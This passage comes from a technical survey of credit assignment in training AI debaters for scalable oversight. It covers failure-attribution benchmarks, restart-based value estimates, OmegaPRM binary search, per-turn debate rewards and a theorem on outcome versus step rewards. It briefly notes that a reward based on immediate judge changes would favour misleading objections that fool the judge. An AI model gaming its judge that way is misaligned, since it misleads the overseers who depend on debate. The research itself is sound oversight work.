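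Scores are higher on a later benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. Guo and colleagues found the decisive step in 80.9 percent of the Magentic-One runs they tested, but in only 56.6 percent of runs by DyLAN, a system based on debate between agents.

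Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports cues in Who&When Pro that help predict the labels. On another benchmark, which mixes the two kinds of failure, a classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. Any errors inserted to train debater B may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

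### When the label and the loss are in different places

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by customer-service agents and found an action that had put the goal out of reach in only 66. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the label went to the point where it gave up. Always choosing the last step, without reading anything, matched the label up to 96 percent of the time on such data.

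Bob's remark about the beaches was a similar omission, since its only harm was using up his last turn. Because a debate has a limited number of turns, an omission does have a decisive turn under best play, which is the last one at which the debater could still have made the winning reply. Blaming the loser's last turn could therefore be a strong rule in short debates, and any cleverer method should have to beat it.

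To measure value under the current policy, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from intermediate points of its own failed runs and counted how often it succeeded. If h_t is the history up to step t, the loss at that step is

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

which is the action's advantage with the sign reversed. They did this for 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 restarts each, and asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in every run. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. At 66 percent of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at five of the ten marked steps that the researchers tested.

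The models may often have marked real mistakes that this agent usually repairs. Such a mistake causes no loss under the current policy, though it would count under Zhang and colleagues' definition. The measured loss is more useful for a policy-gradient update because it estimates the advantage. Using the measurements to decide when to abandon a run and start again raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a model's label slightly lowered it.

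The measurements also showed that runs often fail gradually. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half the total loss, and erosion otherwise. About two thirds of the models' labels were on runs that eroded. For a debate lost this way, a trainer would do better to divide the blame among the turns in proportion to their losses than to look for a single decisive turn.

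The coding agent's results came from software tests, which show whether the program works. In a debate without known answers, every restart would have to end with the judge's verdict, so the measured value would be the chance of persuading the judge.

### Binary search with sampled outcomes

Restarting from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which reduces the work by using binary search to find the first wrong step in a solution. A model writes several continuations from the midpoint. If at least one reaches the known right answer, the first half is treated as sound and the search moves to the second half. Otherwise, the search moves to the first half.

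A machine that should add 2 eight times produces the transcript 2, 4, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17. Continuations from the fourth value, 9, end at 17 instead of 16, so the mistake is in the first half. Continuations from 4 reach 16, but those from 7 do not, so the third step is wrong. With eight continuations per test, these three tests take 24 continuations, compared with 56 for testing all seven positions before the end.

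The search resembles debater B's choices in the halving protocol, but it uses sampled outcomes instead of B's judgement. OmegaPRM therefore needs an answer key to check which continuations succeeded, while B does not. In both methods, an early mistake can be permanent. If the model completes a sound half correctly only 20 percent of the time, all eight continuations fail in 17 percent of tests, and the search then continues in the wrong half.

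In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o ran a binary search on the Magentic-One logs, choosing between halves just by reading, and found the right step 6.9 percent of the time. A 40-step log takes five or six choices, so this rate would mean getting each choice right only about 60 percent of the time.

On practice questions with known answers, sampled continuations could label B's choices even when the argument is in prose and there is no machine to rerun. Searching an ordinary debate for its decisive turn is harder because the opponent also makes mistakes. Suppose Bob's chance of winning starts at 0.7 and becomes 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 over four turns. A binary search tests the middle position, finds 0.3, and eventually selects turn 2. But turn 4 was decisive, because Bob was in a winning position again after turn 3.

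### Rewarding a change of answer

Outside AI safety, "multi-agent debate" usually means that several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The models don't take sides, and there is no judge. Two papers from 2026 describe methods that reward individual contributions to such discussions.

In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a small network decides which earlier answers each model gets to read. Its reward depends on whether the reading model's own answer was right before and after each decision:

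| Answer before and after | Network passes the message on | Network drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +2a | does not occur |
| Right, then wrong | −2a | does not occur |
| Right both times | ka | a |
| Wrong both times | −a/(N − 1) | −a/(N − 1) |

Here N is the number of models, k lies between −1 and 1, and a is a scale factor that is larger in later rounds. With three models, two useless messages followed by one that corrects the answer earn −a/2 − a/2 + 2a = a, so the total reward is still positive. Each decision also gets a discounted share of the rewards for later decisions that it influenced.

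The method credits the decision to pass on a message, not the message itself. On 100 difficult mathematics problems, it reached 68.2 percent accuracy, compared with 65.7 percent when every model read everything. Results varied by two to three points between runs, so this gain is weak evidence for the reward.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, reward the messages' authors. Models called generators answer a question, and critics read those answers and write their own. A critic's reward is R_C = 2R_acc + R_len, where R_acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_len, between −0.5 and 0.5, favours short answers. The update uses

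A_C = R_C − 2acc_G = 2(R_acc − acc_G) + R_len

where acc_G is the share of generators that got the question right. If one generator in three was right, a critic gets about +1.33 for a right answer and −0.67 for a wrong one, before the adjustment for length. If all three were right, repeating their answer earns 0 and spoiling it costs 2.

Pulici and colleagues call this a counterfactual advantage and say it trains critics to improve on the generators. However, acc_G is fixed before the critic writes anything, so in a simple policy-gradient update it is only a baseline, an easily computed estimate of how hard the question is. In their tests, the system raised a small model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.9 to 41.9 percent.

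Both rewards require the true answer to every training question, which debate for scalable oversight is supposed to do without. Prefix-then-diverge and the round rewards of prover-estimator debate need only the judge's decisions. A trainer could adapt the idea of rewarding changes by asking the judge before each turn how likely the speaker is to win. Call this p_t, and let R be the final verdict. A turn credited with every later change in the judge's opinion receives

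R − p_t

This is again the verdict minus a baseline, and it doesn't require knowing the true answers. In the holiday debate, suppose the judge gives Bob a 0.1 chance of winning after the passport objection. He would then get +0.9 for mentioning the expedited service and winning, but only −0.1 for making the remark about beaches and losing. But if the judge had given him a 0.4 chance before he named Bali, that turn would get −0.4 in the debate he lost, even though it was correct.

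Crediting a turn only with the immediate change would avoid this, but would reward misleading objections that the judge believes until the opponent replies.

### Whether training needs to find the turn

All these methods assume that it helps to know which step earned the reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from total rewards takes at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards under certain conditions. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then trains on the fitted rewards as if they were real.

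Suppose one fixed policy has produced n independent runs of H steps. Let J(π) be the true average reward of another policy π, and Ĵ(π) its average under the fitted rewards. Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) √(C(π) log(|R| / δ) / n)

The set R of candidate reward functions must contain the true one. The environment must also be Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The coverage measure C(π) is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π reaches the pair to how often the recorded policy did.

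The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fitted rewards are right for each step. If two ways of dividing the reward give the same total on every run, they rank all policies in the same order. So a learner can, in principle, find a good policy without finding the decisive turn.

The comparison is less informative for debate, because the only true reward is the verdict, which arrives after the last turn. The "step rewards" in the theorem would therefore be zeros followed by the verdict. Labels that identify the false half of a computation for B contain more information than that, so the theorem doesn't show that such labels are of little use.

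Jia and colleagues do consider one richer label. They prove that a trainer who can restart runs can use any policy's advantages as step rewards, because the best policy under those rewards is also best under the original ones. Using expected results as the step rewards instead can fail. Suppose Bob can open with a safe objection or a subtle one, and currently picks each half the time. After the safe one, he wins 60 percent of debates whatever he says next. After the subtle one, he usually follows up badly and wins 30 percent, but the right follow-up would win 80 percent.

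| Bob's plan | True chance of winning | Sum of expected results | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe objection, any follow-up | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |
| Subtle objection, right follow-up | 0.80 | 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 | −0.15 + 0.50 = 0.35 |

Rewarding Bob after each turn with the change in his chance of winning favours the better plan, while rewarding him with his current chance of winning would favour the worse one.

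Of the main theorem's conditions, coverage is the hardest for free-text debate to meet. Suppose a task has 20 choices between two options, and its runs were recorded while a policy chose at random. If the state after each choice doesn't depend on the earlier choices, C is 2 for a policy that always chooses correctly. If the state contains the entire history, only one run in 2²⁰ makes all 20 correct choices, so C is about a million, and the number of runs in the bound grows in proportion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this happens with language models whose state is all the text so far, and a debate transcript is a state of this kind.

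Recursive protocols may have an advantage here, because the remaining claim can replace the transcript. In the halving protocol, "8 becomes 13 in two steps" poses the same problem for B however the debate reached it, and the same small claim can come up in debates about many different computations. Experience from one debate can then apply to positions in others, though it doesn't help much with a new computation whose claims B has never seen.

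Self-play also breaks the condition that the data come from one fixed policy in a fixed environment. For Bob, Alice is part of the environment, and she changes as she trains. Old debates show how an earlier Alice answered his objections, but the current Alice may answer differently. Jia and colleagues leave learning from newly collected data to future work, and their theorem covers only one learner. A trainer could freeze Alice and collect a fixed set of debates for Bob, but the result would then hold only against that Alice.

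Even with good coverage, a polynomial factor can add a lot of work when people judge the debates. For a fixed error, the number of runs in the bound grows as H³, so going from two turns to 20 multiplies it by 1,000. Free-text training has so far given each debater only one or two turns, and accuracy improved even when both of a debater's turns shared one reward. These results don't show whether a single verdict would be enough in a 20-turn debate.
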